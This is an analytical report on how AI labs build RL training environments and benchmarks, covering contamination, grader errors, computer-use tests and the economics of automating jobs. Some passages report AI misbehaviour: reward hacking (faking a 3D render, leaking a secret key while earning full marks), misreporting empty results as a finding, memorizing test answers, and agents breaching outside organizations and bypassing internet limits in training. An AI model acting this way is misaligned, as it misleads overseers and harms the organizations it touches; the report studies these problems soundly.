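Karpathy (2025) made a similar complaint a month later in his *2025 LLM Year in Review*. A program can usually check a benchmark's answers, so a developer can easily turn the benchmark into an RL environment or use it as a template for synthetic data. He thought teams inevitably build environments close to the small areas that benchmarks cover, and wrote that "training on the test set is a new art form". Neither he nor Sutskever gave measurements, and Sutskever was partly repeating what he had heard about other companies.

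### Practice and tests from the same suppliers

The trade makes this kind of training easy, because an environment with a grader can be used for practice or as a test, and some suppliers get requests for both. An employee of one startup told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. Prime Intellect, the startup whose environments hub Karpathy praised, has offered bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks. Another person in the trade thought the best task writers were probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used".

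Kourabi and Patel note that the experts who write training tasks for AI labs are the sort a developer would hire to build a test like GDPval. Scale AI sells RL environments, and its site also has leaderboards for tests, including Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* and SWE-bench Pro.

This doesn't show that any vendor has sold benchmark answers to a lab, or that Scale's training tasks resemble its benchmarks. A less obvious risk is that the people who write training tasks and benchmarks share the same habits. If they prefer tasks with clear instructions that require a single file, models will get little practice with vague requests, and the benchmarks won't reveal the weakness.

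### What OpenAI found in its coding tests

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, became the standard test of coding agents. Each of its 500 repair tasks, drawn from 12 public Python projects, has a written description of the problem and tests that the model can't see. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI investigated the slowdown and reported its findings in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

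Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's older models had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description didn't. One test passed only if a new function was named "get_annotation", a name the description didn't give. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that failed only because of faulty tests would score about 83.6%.

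A model trained on the original repairs can score higher. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month improvement. Older models may have solved some of them too, so memorization doesn't necessarily explain the improvement, but it could easily hide a real change of that size.

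OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one task's description and repair when given only its identification number.

This problem, known as contamination, is different from the one Sutskever described. The projects are public, and the models could have read the repairs while learning to predict text, without any purchased environment. The possible faults affect scores in different ways:

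| Cause | Effect on the score | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has seen the answers | Too high | Ask it to recite them, or write new tasks |
| Tests reject correct work | Too low, unless the model remembers what the tests want | Have engineers review the tests |
| Tests accept incomplete work | Too high | Have engineers review the repairs that passed |
| The model practised on similar tasks | Accurate for similar tasks, misleading about other work | Test it on other work |

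OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where it found less contamination. The best score on that benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass.

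Broken tasks can explain only part of that rise. The engineers judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken. Even if models had failed all of these at the start and passed all of them by the end, that would account for only 34 of the 57 points, so at least 23 points must have come from the other tasks. Memory could still explain some of those gains, since the code is public, but OpenAI's probes found that models remembered much less of this benchmark. Models therefore probably did improve at this kind of repair. The audit can't show whether they became better programmers in general or just had a lot of practice at similar repairs.

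### From professional tasks to freelance projects

Outside coding, GDPval contrasts sharply with the Remote Labor Index. *GDPval* (2025) reports that its tasks take a professional seven hours on average. CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts' work quality* reported that the best model tied or won 47% of comparisons when OpenAI introduced the test in September 2025. By January 2026, GPT-5.2 had reached about 71%.

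*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) instead tested AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects from Upwork, including architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief and files, along with the work a professional delivered. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. GPT-5.2 later also scored 2.5% (six projects), despite scoring 71% on GDPval.

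The freelance scores have since risen quickly. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. By November 10, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%.

Newer GDPval results are harder to compare with these because Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that evaluates models, uses its own version of the test and rates models with a points system like the one used in chess. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which under the usual chess formula means Sol would win about 56% of direct comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, and did better than Sol on two other tests of office work. This is some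 evidence against the idea that laboratories tune every release to every well-known benchmark.

GPT-5.2's scores on the two tests could differ this much even without any training aimed at GDPval. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index involve far more 3D modelling, video and audio than GDPval tasks, and many have several parts that must fit together. If a project had 11 parts and a model did each one well enough 71% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all 11 right only 2.3% of the time. The length of the work is a weaker explanation, because models do no worse on Remote Labor Index projects that took the freelancers longer.

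Scores also depend on how researchers run the models. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticized the work and sent it back. These results combined new models with an improved set-up, so the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

One detail about programming fits Sutskever's explanation better. Coding environments are abundant, yet Welingelichte Kringen reports that programming projects in the index still often go wrong, while models do well at sound effects, logos and written reports. However, some of the projects involve building games, and current models are bad at playing a real-time game to check that it works, so a model could program very well and still fail those projects.

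Laboratories may also have started training models for this kind of freelance work. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel noticed that spending on data for photography, music and design had increased. Neurohive's *Remote Labor Index* describes ten published example projects from the index, and a developer could commission thousands of similar ones from freelancers. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether such training contributed to the jump to 41.3%.

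### When a benchmark is a good training target

If a laboratory commissioned those projects and its model could then design a logo that a paying client accepts, the client would have no reason to care how the model learned to do it. When a benchmark is close enough to a job, training for the benchmark also prepares the model for the job, and a narrow skill is enough as long as it covers the work. This is the best reply to Sutskever, and it supports Patel's first remedy of widening the collection of environments.

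The strength of this reply depends on what the benchmark leaves out. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test of professional work. They expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, for instance, include no conversations with the client and no work that continues for months. A model trained to complete every project in the index could still fail to ask a client for clarification when it was needed.

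The grader also has to be close to the job. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a bathroom in 3D and render it realistically. It made a crude 3D model and generated an attractive picture separately. An evaluator who looked only at the picture would miss this, and training a model with such a grader would teach it to fake more pictures.

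The reply is therefore strongest for common, self-contained tasks with reliable graders. It gives much less support to the idea that environments will lead to broad job automation.

### Testing models on work they could not have practised

To tell whether higher scores reflect better skills, researchers need tasks that no developer could have prepared for. Employers in several industries could supply work that their staff finished after a model's training ended, along with the messages and files the staff had. The managers who normally approve such work would grade it without knowing whether a person or a model had done it. Researchers would use each task only once, because a published task can become training material.

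They would also need new tasks in the style of the old benchmark. Suppose a laboratory trains one copy of a model on benchmark-like environments and leaves another copy without them. The numbers below are invented, but they show how the results could distinguish between explanations:

| What the training produced | Gain on the old benchmark | Gain on new tasks in the same style | Gain on employers' tasks |
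|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized answers | 20 points | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow skill | 20 points | 20 points | 2 points |
| Broader skill | 20 points | 20 points | 15 points |

Showing that a skill is narrow requires comparing gains, because a low score on the employers' tasks may only mean that those tasks are harder. Only a laboratory could train the two copies, but outsiders could run all three tests on each new model and see whether the scores rise together.

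Epoch AI has run the closest test so far. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of the two models' work if an employee had submitted it.

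The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of its runs returned nothing. It then reported the empty results as an important finding about the models it was testing. A benchmark that supplied the settings would not have exposed this mistake. But Hong and colleagues also had to drop one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that step.

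In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer and older models, including Fable 5.2, met Epoch's standard for employees. Fable 5.2 scored more than twice as high as Fable 5.1 on the Remote Labor Index. That gain may not have carried over to Epoch's work, or Fable 5.2 may have improved a great deal at that work and still fallen short of the standard. Epoch is also a single employer with unusual work. A convincing answer would need many employers to grade several generations of models on tasks the laboratories had never seen.

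## Which kinds of work can be simulated and graded

A developer can turn work into RL practice only if the work is both checkable and replayable. It is checkable if a program, a model or a person can reliably tell whether an attempt succeeded. It is replayable if many attempts can start from the same situation, as in the pivot-table task. Some work has only one of these properties. Ordering a parcel from a real shop is checkable but not replayable, because a developer can't have a thousand agents place the same order. Answering an essay question is replayable, but it may not be checkable because graders may disagree about which essay is best.

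### Why computer use lagged behind coding

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Patel asked why models had improved more slowly at computer use (operating ordinary software through its screens) than at coding. Most computer tasks are easy to check, but he thinks one underrated reason is that they are hard to replay. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project and have them all try to add the same missing feature. The same agents can't all practise one checkout on Amazon's website, because Amazon would detect and block them. Barber and Denain note that Amazon already blocks most AI agents and has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool.

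Being able to replay a task matters because models need many attempts to learn which actions work. Developers can build copies of Gmail or Slack for models to practise on, but this takes a lot of labour, and a good copy of Slack can cost around $300,000.

Other causes Patel mentions are that models' early training includes much less high-quality visual material than text, and that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens of a model's working memory.

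### Computer-use scores in 2026

If lack of replay held computer use back, scores should rise once developers have good copies to practise in. Scores are already high on short tasks. The original OSWorld benchmark has desktop tasks that take a person about two minutes. For its corrected version, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists scores of 86.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 90.2% for the best specialized agent in August 2026.

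Longer tasks are much harder. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has 108 tasks that take a person a median of 1.6 hours, using desktop programs and 31 websites that the researchers host. Tasks have 27 checkpoints on average. A model must pass all of a task's checkpoints to complete it, but earns a partial score for passing some.

| Model | Who reported the score | Version of the test | Full completion | Partial score |
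|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yuan and colleagues | June release, 108 tasks | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | Snorkel AI | Not stated | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | Snorkel AI | Not stated | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | August release | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | August release, modified | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | August release, offline tasks only | Not given | 72.6% |

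The Opus 5 entries come from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard in late November. Snorkel AI, a partner in the benchmark, doesn't explain why they differ. The blog of Vellum, a software company, relays Anthropic's figures. Steel.dev, which tracks published scores, warns that the August release changed the tasks and grading, and that Anthropic modified them further for Fable 5.1. OpenAI used only the offline tasks, which number 82 according to *RSIAgent* (2026). The scores therefore can't be used to rank the models, but all three Opus 5 runs in the table beat the Opus 4.8 run. One Opus 5 run on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, at the lowest effort setting, completed only 18.8% of tasks.

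The average partial score of 77.7% overstates how close the model came to finishing the tasks it got partly wrong, because it includes the 44.3% of tasks on which the model got everything right. On the rest, it earned about 60% of the points. An employer who receives an expense claim of that quality still has to find the mistakes.

The improvement fits Patel's explanation but doesn't confirm it, because newer models also have better vision and longer working memories, and the laboratories haven't published how many copied applications they trained on. Yuan and colleagues found that 44% of the tasks a person could do in under half an hour were still hard for the models. Some failures have little to do with replay. In one task, a model has to close an advertisement that drifts across a hotel-booking page. It locates the button from a still image, but the button has moved by the time it clicks.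 More often, the models failed by losing track of instructions, missing messages that arrived partway through the task or submitting work without checking it.

Coding and computer use also overlap more than Patel's comparison suggests. GPT-5.5 handled 77 of the 108 tasks mainly by writing code or editing files directly, so practice at coding can help with office work. This approach can also cause errors, as when the model edited the underlying file of a purchase-order spreadsheet and overwrote a row it was supposed to leave alone.

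Long tasks are also expensive to repeat. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt at its strongest setting, so a group of 64 attempts would cost about $4,600. A lab running its own model would pay less than the public price, but would still get far fewer attempts per dollar than on two-minute tasks.

### A bug, an expense claim and a court case

Bug fixing takes the least work to simulate, because the environment developer mainly has to restore an old version of the project. The grader runs the tests that failed because of the bug, plus others that already passed and should still pass. This leaves out deciding whether the bug was worth fixing that week, and the tests can miss bad design. Still, the developer can simulate the central part of the job almost perfectly, because the simulation uses the project's real code.

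An expense claim takes more work to simulate. In one task that Yuan and colleagues describe, an academic wants to be reimbursed for a conference and a talk at Stanford. The environment has copies of an email service, a bank and an expense system, as well as a policy document and an earlier claim. The model has to find the employee number in the earlier claim and the correct account code for each expense in the policy. One receipt lists four nights at $461.50, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38, and the bank statement should show the total of $2,353.99. A new email can arrive and change the claim while the model is working.

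The grader checks the submitted form and its attachments. In the published example, a model took 493 steps and scored 0.76, because it got details of the daily allowance wrong and left out some supporting images. The simulation ends when the model submits the claim. At a real company, the approver might reject it three weeks later, or the finance office might have an unwritten rule about hotels. A builder could add these complications, but only after learning about them from someone who works there.

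A court case is different because the important part happens outside the computer. A developer can simulate the case file and the legal database, and have models play the judge and the opposing lawyer. A rubric can be used to check whether a brief cites the right precedents and answers the other side's strongest argument. On Snorkel AI's test of legal workflows, the best model passed 46.0% of tasks. A model trained against a simulated judge learns to persuade that judge, and nobody can rerun a real trial to see whether the same argument would have worked.

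The verdict is checkable, but it provides very little to learn from. Suppose one strategy wins 50% of evenly matched cases and a better one wins 55%. A standard statistical test would need roughly this many cases per strategy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

cases = 7.84 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

A simulator could run that many attempts quickly, but a law firm would need years, and no two of its cases would be quite alike. A grader can use past cases to check whether a model predicts the recorded verdict, which would train a good forecaster, but the record can't show how the judge would have ruled if the lawyers had argued differently.

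Patel makes the same point about building a business or winning an election, but these are extreme examples. Lawyers spend much of their time on documents, and a developer can simulate much of that work without simulating a trial. Douglas and Bricken's plan to collect data one task at a time could therefore automate much of a law firm's paperwork and still leave the firm needing lawyers.

### How often graders are wrong

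When a program can't check the result, developers often have a second model grade it against a rubric. For an email to a customer, the model might check whether the email states the new delivery date and avoids promising a refund. Breaking the judgment into yes-or-no questions makes it more consistent, but the grader can only reward qualities that somebody thought to write down.

Yuan and colleagues tested four models as graders on work from 20 tasks. The models' grades matched people's on 93.0% to 98.5% of the yes-or-no items, and matched more often on text than on images. The researchers had already refined these items, which made up only 11.5% of the benchmark's points. On whole freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety's automated judge passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's attempts as people did.

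On hard tasks, even a grader that makes few errors can reward many failures. Suppose a model succeeds on 2% of its attempts, and the grader passes every success but also wrongly passes 1.5% of failures. In a group of 64 attempts, it would pass about 1.3 successes and 0.9 failures, so about 42% of the rewarded attempts would be failures. If the model succeeded half the time, that share would be only about 1.5%. Long office tasks have low success rates, so they need more accurate graders than easy tasks.

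Graders also reject good work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 15.3% of these scores were wrong. In 10.7% of cases the grader had rejected acceptable work, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken. One broken task asked for the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery. The study did not review attempts scored as successes, so it gives no estimate of how often graders pass bad work.

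Error rates varied by type of work. The researchers found no wrong scores among 24 attempts in ServiceNow, a system that companies use to manage internal requests, where the grader only has to look up fields in a database. Five of 23 tasks on the live web were broken because of problems such as dead search engines and pages that required visitors to prove they were human. The sample is small, but it suggests that company systems are a good fit for RL, since developers can copy them and check the records afterwards.

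### Simulated colleagues and customers

Many jobs involve asking someone for missing information. Yuan and colleagues have a model play the user and answer from a fixed set of facts. In one task, an applicant for a student visa has a bank certificate for $12,000 but needs to show $18,000. A good agent notices the shortfall and asks for a new certificate before submitting the application. Claude Opus 4.7 did this but lost points because of a fault in the grading.

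People who reviewed the simulated users' replies judged 95.8% to 100% of them reasonable, depending on the model. The simulated users therefore seem to make few obvious mistakes, but they may still differ from actual customers, who may be angry, answer a different question or leave out the one fact that matters. To measure realism, researchers would have to compare simulated conversations with real ones from the same job. Calming a customer down is probably harder to teach with simulated users than asking for a missing document.

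### Reward hacking and buggy copies

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might search online for the solution or find the original fix in the project's later history. One founder said guarding against this takes "many many iterations". Reward hacking remained a leading concern even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

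Graders for office tasks can have similar loopholes. If a task asks for the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the places along the way, a driving route passes. Yuan and colleagues looked for such loopholes by having coding agents write tests that tried to exploit the graders, and by reading models' attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned full marks from the main grader for preparing and uploading a software project, but their separate safety checks found that it had left a secret access key in the files. Training a model with that grader would have rewarded it for leaking the key.

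Buggy copies of software cause a different problem. The laboratory researcher who complained to Barber and Denain about useless environments blamed builders who "vibe code" their copies, meaning they have an AI write them without checking the result carefully. Suppose the date filter on a copied travel site doesn't work. A model can learn to score well by ignoring the filter, then ignore a working filter on the real site. If a bug makes the task impossible, every attempt fails and wastes computing.

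A developer can't tell from a zero pass rate whether a task is difficult or broken. One way to find out is to have another person solve it without seeing the answer. Yuan and colleagues had two people complete each of their tasks from start to finish. If this took 1.6 hours per person, checking 10,000 tasks would take 32,000 hours, or 16 working years, not counting time to fix mistakes. Even with two people checking each task, the benchmark's August release changed tasks and grading less than two months after the June release.

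Growth also makes the checkers harder to supervise. Buyers want tasks based on experts' knowledge, but contractors can save time by having a language model write them. A researcher asked Barber and Denain how a company could be sure that contractors weren't doing this and had really verified their work. Hiring more experts increases the number of tasks quickly, but someone has to check them, and a hurried reviewer may miss the same gaps as the task's writer.

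### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026, safety problems also limited how much RL training laboratories could run. OpenAI paused some of its RL training for two weeks that summer, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached three outside organizations during evaluations, paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

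In September, an agent acted outside its limits during an OpenAI training run. OpenAI then paused all other training that involved tools for its most capable models until it had better safeguards, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This restriction was broad because almost all office work involves tools.

A two-week pause takes up about 4% of a year's training time, and OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November. So far, the pauses look more like delays than a limit on RL. But developers who want to simulate more of the economy face a tradeoff between realism and safety. Realistic office practice requires email, web access and passwords, and each makes an agent's mistakes more dangerous if the environment isn't properly sealed. Removing them makes training safer but gives the model less practice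 at the work it will have to do.

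## What environments cost and what the automated labor is worth

Even an expensive set of environments costs very little compared with the salaries of the people whose work it imitates, so developers have a reason to buy environments even if much of the training is disappointing. Whether an employer saves money by using the trained model depends on other costs, some far larger than the price of the environments.

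### What buyers pay

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees agreed that most tasks sell for $200 to $2,000. An especially complex software engineering task can sell for $20,000, but this is rare. A copy of an application costs from about $20,000 for a simple website to about $300,000 for a good imitation of Slack. Kourabi and Patel describe the website copies as one-time purchases that laboratories reuse for later models. A $300,000 copy adds $1,000 to the cost of each task if it supports 300 tasks, and $100 if it supports 3,000.

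Buyers pay roughly four to five times as much if they want a task or environment to themselves. At that rate, a task that sells for $2,000 without exclusivity would cost $8,000 to $10,000.

Much of the price pays for skilled labor. Experts at Mercor earn an average of $111 an hour, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, and the company's chief executive says the laboratories want three to four times as much as it can supply. At the top of the market, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports, recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for attorneys. A budget of $2,000 buys 18 hours of work at Mercor's average rate and five hours at $400.

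Some tasks cost more than $2,000 just to make. Mechanize tells applicants that one engineer typically spends about a week on a task, most of it on quality assurance. A job-board copy of Mechanize's *AI Trainer / RL Task Designer* listing gives a salary of $300,000, or about $6,000 a week. Interns earn $100 an hour, according to Welcome to the Jungle's *Software Engineering Internship, Mechanize*, so a 40-hour week costs $4,000. Mechanize could recover these costs by selling a task to several laboratories or by charging one of them for exclusive use. Its tasks are probably harder than most.

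The newest figures, from December 2026, are for the company records from which some environments are built. Ooak, a Paris startup, turns companies' emails, chats and project files into training environments. *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* (Shao, 2026) reports, citing Ooak's chief executive, that the startup pays $50,000 to $1 million per deal to license these records. Ooak then has to remove personal details and piece together records from different tools, so laboratories presumably pay considerably more for the finished environments.

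### The computing behind each task

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated what a laboratory spends on computing to train on one task. They started from the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged for output from its Grok 4 model, because a laboratory that trains on its chips gives up the chance to sell their output. In their experience, an attempt at a demanding task already took about 100,000 tokens. Attempts were getting five times longer each year, so they expected 500,000 tokens within a year. With 64 attempts per task, one training run costs

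500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 attempts = $480

Laboratories reuse tasks across experiments and final training runs. Five uses bring the total to $2,400 per task.

The Mechanize founders concluded that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars for each task, since training on poor tasks would waste expensive computing. If the computing used to train on a task costs $2,400, replacing a $100 task with a $2,000 one raises the total cost by 76%, from $2,500 to $4,400. The better task is worth buying if the model learns at least 76% more from it. If the computing cost only $100, the same replacement would multiply the total by more than ten, and few tasks would be that much better.

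This is a good argument against very cheap tasks. The founders go further and predict that spending per task on data and on computing will rise in proportion. Their prediction depends on how much more a model learns from a better task, which they don't measure. They also sell expensive tasks.

Greenblatt agreed with the direction of the argument but thought it overstated what laboratories would spend on the average environment within a year, perhaps by ten times or more. In his Redwood Research essay, he had estimated that the computing for a hard software engineering task costs $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each. In the discussion that followed, he argued for a lower cost because laboratories also train on many smaller tasks that need fewer tokens, and because public prices can easily be three times what the computing costs them. He also expected spending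 on environments to be about a tenth of spending on RL computing, because laboratories can buy more chips through an established industry but can't quickly expand the supply of good environments.

The estimate varies widely with its assumptions, including the number of attempts per question. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* notes that developers use anywhere from a few to hundreds.

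| Change to Mechanize's assumptions | Computing per task over five uses |
|---|---|
| None | $2,400 |
| Computing costs a third of the public price | $800 |
| 100,000 tokens per attempt | $480 |
| Both of these | $160 |
| 8 attempts instead of 64 | $300 |
| 256 attempts instead of 64 | $9,600 |

Developers normally spread a training run over many tasks. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay thought his figure was 10 to 100 times too low because 100 training steps with 100 attempts each make 10,000 attempts, but that would be right only if the model attempted the same task at every step.

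For long office tasks, even Mechanize's figure may be too low. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $72 per attempt on OSWorld 2.0. At that rate, using a task five times, with 64 attempts each time, would cost about $23,000. Greenblatt is probably right about the typical task, but Mechanize may be right about the long tasks that matter most for replacing workers. The prices Barber and Denain heard in early 2026 were mostly below the few thousand dollars Mechanize had predicted for that summer.

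### A break-even case

Consider an occupation of 100,000 people who each earn $60,000 a year. Their combined wages are $6 billion. A developer buys 5,000 tasks at $2,000 and spends $2,400 on computing for each:

5,000 × ($2,000 + $2,400) = $22 million

This is 0.37% of the occupation's annual wages, or what its workers earn in a little over seven working hours. If there were no other costs, saving the annual wages of 367 of the 100,000 workers would pay for the training.

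Nobody knows whether 5,000 tasks would be enough, but their total cost would be small relative to wages even at much higher prices. At $20,000 per task, the total is $112 million, or 1.9% of the occupation's annual wages. If each task instead costs $2,000 and needs $23,000 of computing, the total is $125 million, or 2.1%. Wages understate what employers pay. *AlphaEval* (2026), a test of AI agents on companies' production work, multiplies US wages by 1.3 to include benefits such as health care and retirement contributions. On that basis, the occupation costs its employers $7.8 billion a year.

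The training may also fail. If one purchase in ten produced a model that could do the job, each success would cost $220 million, still under 4% of a year's wages. But the outcomes of the purchases aren't independent. If models fall short because they can't learn a particular company's habits, as Patel argues, all ten could fail for the same reason. Partial success is also more likely than complete success. The model might process invoices well but handle disputes badly, so the employer would save less and still need a person for the job.

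### Paying for every hour of work

The developer pays for training once, but somebody pays for computing each time the model works. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a METR chart to estimate this cost for models available in 2025, dividing the cost of an attempt at a software task by the hours a person would need to do the task. By this measure, a human engineer costs about $120 an hour.

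At their cheapest, the models cost from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 an hour for OpenAI's o3. They cost much more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. On tasks of an hour and a half, its full limit, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times the engineer's pay, and it failed half the tasks.

The workers in the break-even case earn about $30 an hour, a quarter of what the engineer costs. Together they work 200 million hours a year, so Ord's range gives very different results:

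| Computing per hour of human work | Yearly cost for the whole occupation | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | $80 million | 1.3% |
| $13 | $2.6 billion | 43% |
| $40 | $8 billion | 133% |
| $120 | $24 billion | 400% |

Even the lowest figure is more than three times the $22 million spent on training. These costs are also per attempt. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average for each success, which raises the cost from $13 to $26 and leaves almost no saving, even if someone can recognize the failures for free.

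Ord warns that METR's costs for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high. He also had only a few models to compare, all on software tasks. Opus 4.8 offers a rough comparison for office work in 2026. It cost $72 per task on tasks that take a person a median of 1.6 hours, or about $45 per hour of human work, and it completed only a fifth of them.

Some automated work, such as image recognition, is far cheaper to run than an agent that spends hours reading files and trying things, because labeling a picture takes much less computing. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) treats the running costs of image recognition as small compared with the other costs, even for a worker who makes one decision every second.

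Prices also fall quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, $45 would become $4.50 to $9 after one year. Epoch AI cautions that small, cheap models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks but tend to be more brittle, so the decline may be slower for real work. *Burning the Bridge* (2026) cites a fall from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens in under two years for models that matched GPT-3.5 on a standard test, but notes that the price of an agent's work can differ from the price of its tokens. An agent may use many more tokens than a chatbot.

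Employers can also save by choosing a better harness. According to *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of research on such systems, the same model can cost substantially different amounts under different harnesses while succeeding about equally often. High running costs can therefore delay automation by a few years, but they are unlikely to prevent it for any fixed kind of work. They matter more for work that only the newest and most expensive model can do.

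### Checking the work and fitting it into a company

Someone usually has to check the results. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) includes this in a simple rule. For each hour of human work, a firm switches to AI when

computing, including retries + wage × hours of review and correction < wage

If the wage is $30 an hour and staff need 15 minutes to review work that would take them an hour to do, the firm saves money only if computing costs less than $22.50. If computing costs $10, the firm pays $17.50 in total and saves $12.50 an hour, or $2.5 billion a year across the occupation. If review takes 40 minutes, it costs $20 and the saving disappears. If review takes the full hour, the firm saves nothing even if computing is free.

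If each hour of work also needs 15 minutes of human review, an occupation of 100,000 people still needs 25,000 people's worth of work. That would be an enormous change for the other 75,000, but it falls short of broad job automation.

In regulated fields such as health care and finance, human review may persist even after models become accurate. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which the risk of breaking the rules can cancel AI's cost advantage and keep people and AI working together. The size of the effect depends on the paper's weights for risk.

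Employers also have to connect the model to their records, set its permissions and reorganize the work around it. Suppose this setup costs $200,000. An employer that replaces the hours of 20 workers saves $500,000 a year and recovers the money in about five months. An employer that replaces the hours of two workers saves $50,000 a year and needs four years, by which time it may have changed its software. Small employers may wait for a product that needs little setup, even when the model is good enough.

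### Upkeep and falling wages

Laboratories can keep reusing a copy of a website, but they need harder tasks as models improve. Halluminate is a San Francisco startup that simulates financial work. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, said it has to make its environments about twice as complex every six to eight months to keep improving the leading models (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). This can mean more files, harder reasoning or longer tasks.

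If costs doubled at the same rate, replacing the $22 million set would cost $62 million to $88 million after one year and $500 million to $1.4 billion after three, a large share of the possible savings. But bookkeeping doesn't become more complex that quickly, so once a model can do the job, the developer only has to keep up with changes in software and rules. Replacing a fifth of the tasks each year would cost $4.4 million annually. Wu's estimate matters most if models are still far from competent, because the developer would then have to pay for several rounds of harder tasks before a model could do the job.

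Falling wages can also reduce the savings. If cheap AI work pushed pay in the occupation down by a third, from $30 to $20 an hour, the AI system would cost $15 ($10 for computing and $5 for 15 minutes of review), and the saving would shrink by 60%, from $12.50 to $5. Workers would still have lost income, but less of it would be available to pay for AI. Heavy demand for chips could also reduce the saving by raising the price of computing.

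### The costs that decide the result

The table below changes one assumption at a time. The starting case has $10 of computing and 15 minutes of review per hour of work. It assumes that all employers switch at once and leaves out their integration costs, so the totals are useful only for comparison.

| Assumption | First-year saving after training costs |
|---|---|
| Starting case | $2.48 billion |
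| Tasks cost $20,000 each instead of $2,000 | $2.39 billion |
| Training works only on the tenth purchase | $2.28 billion |
| Computing costs $20 an hour instead of $10 | $0.48 billion |
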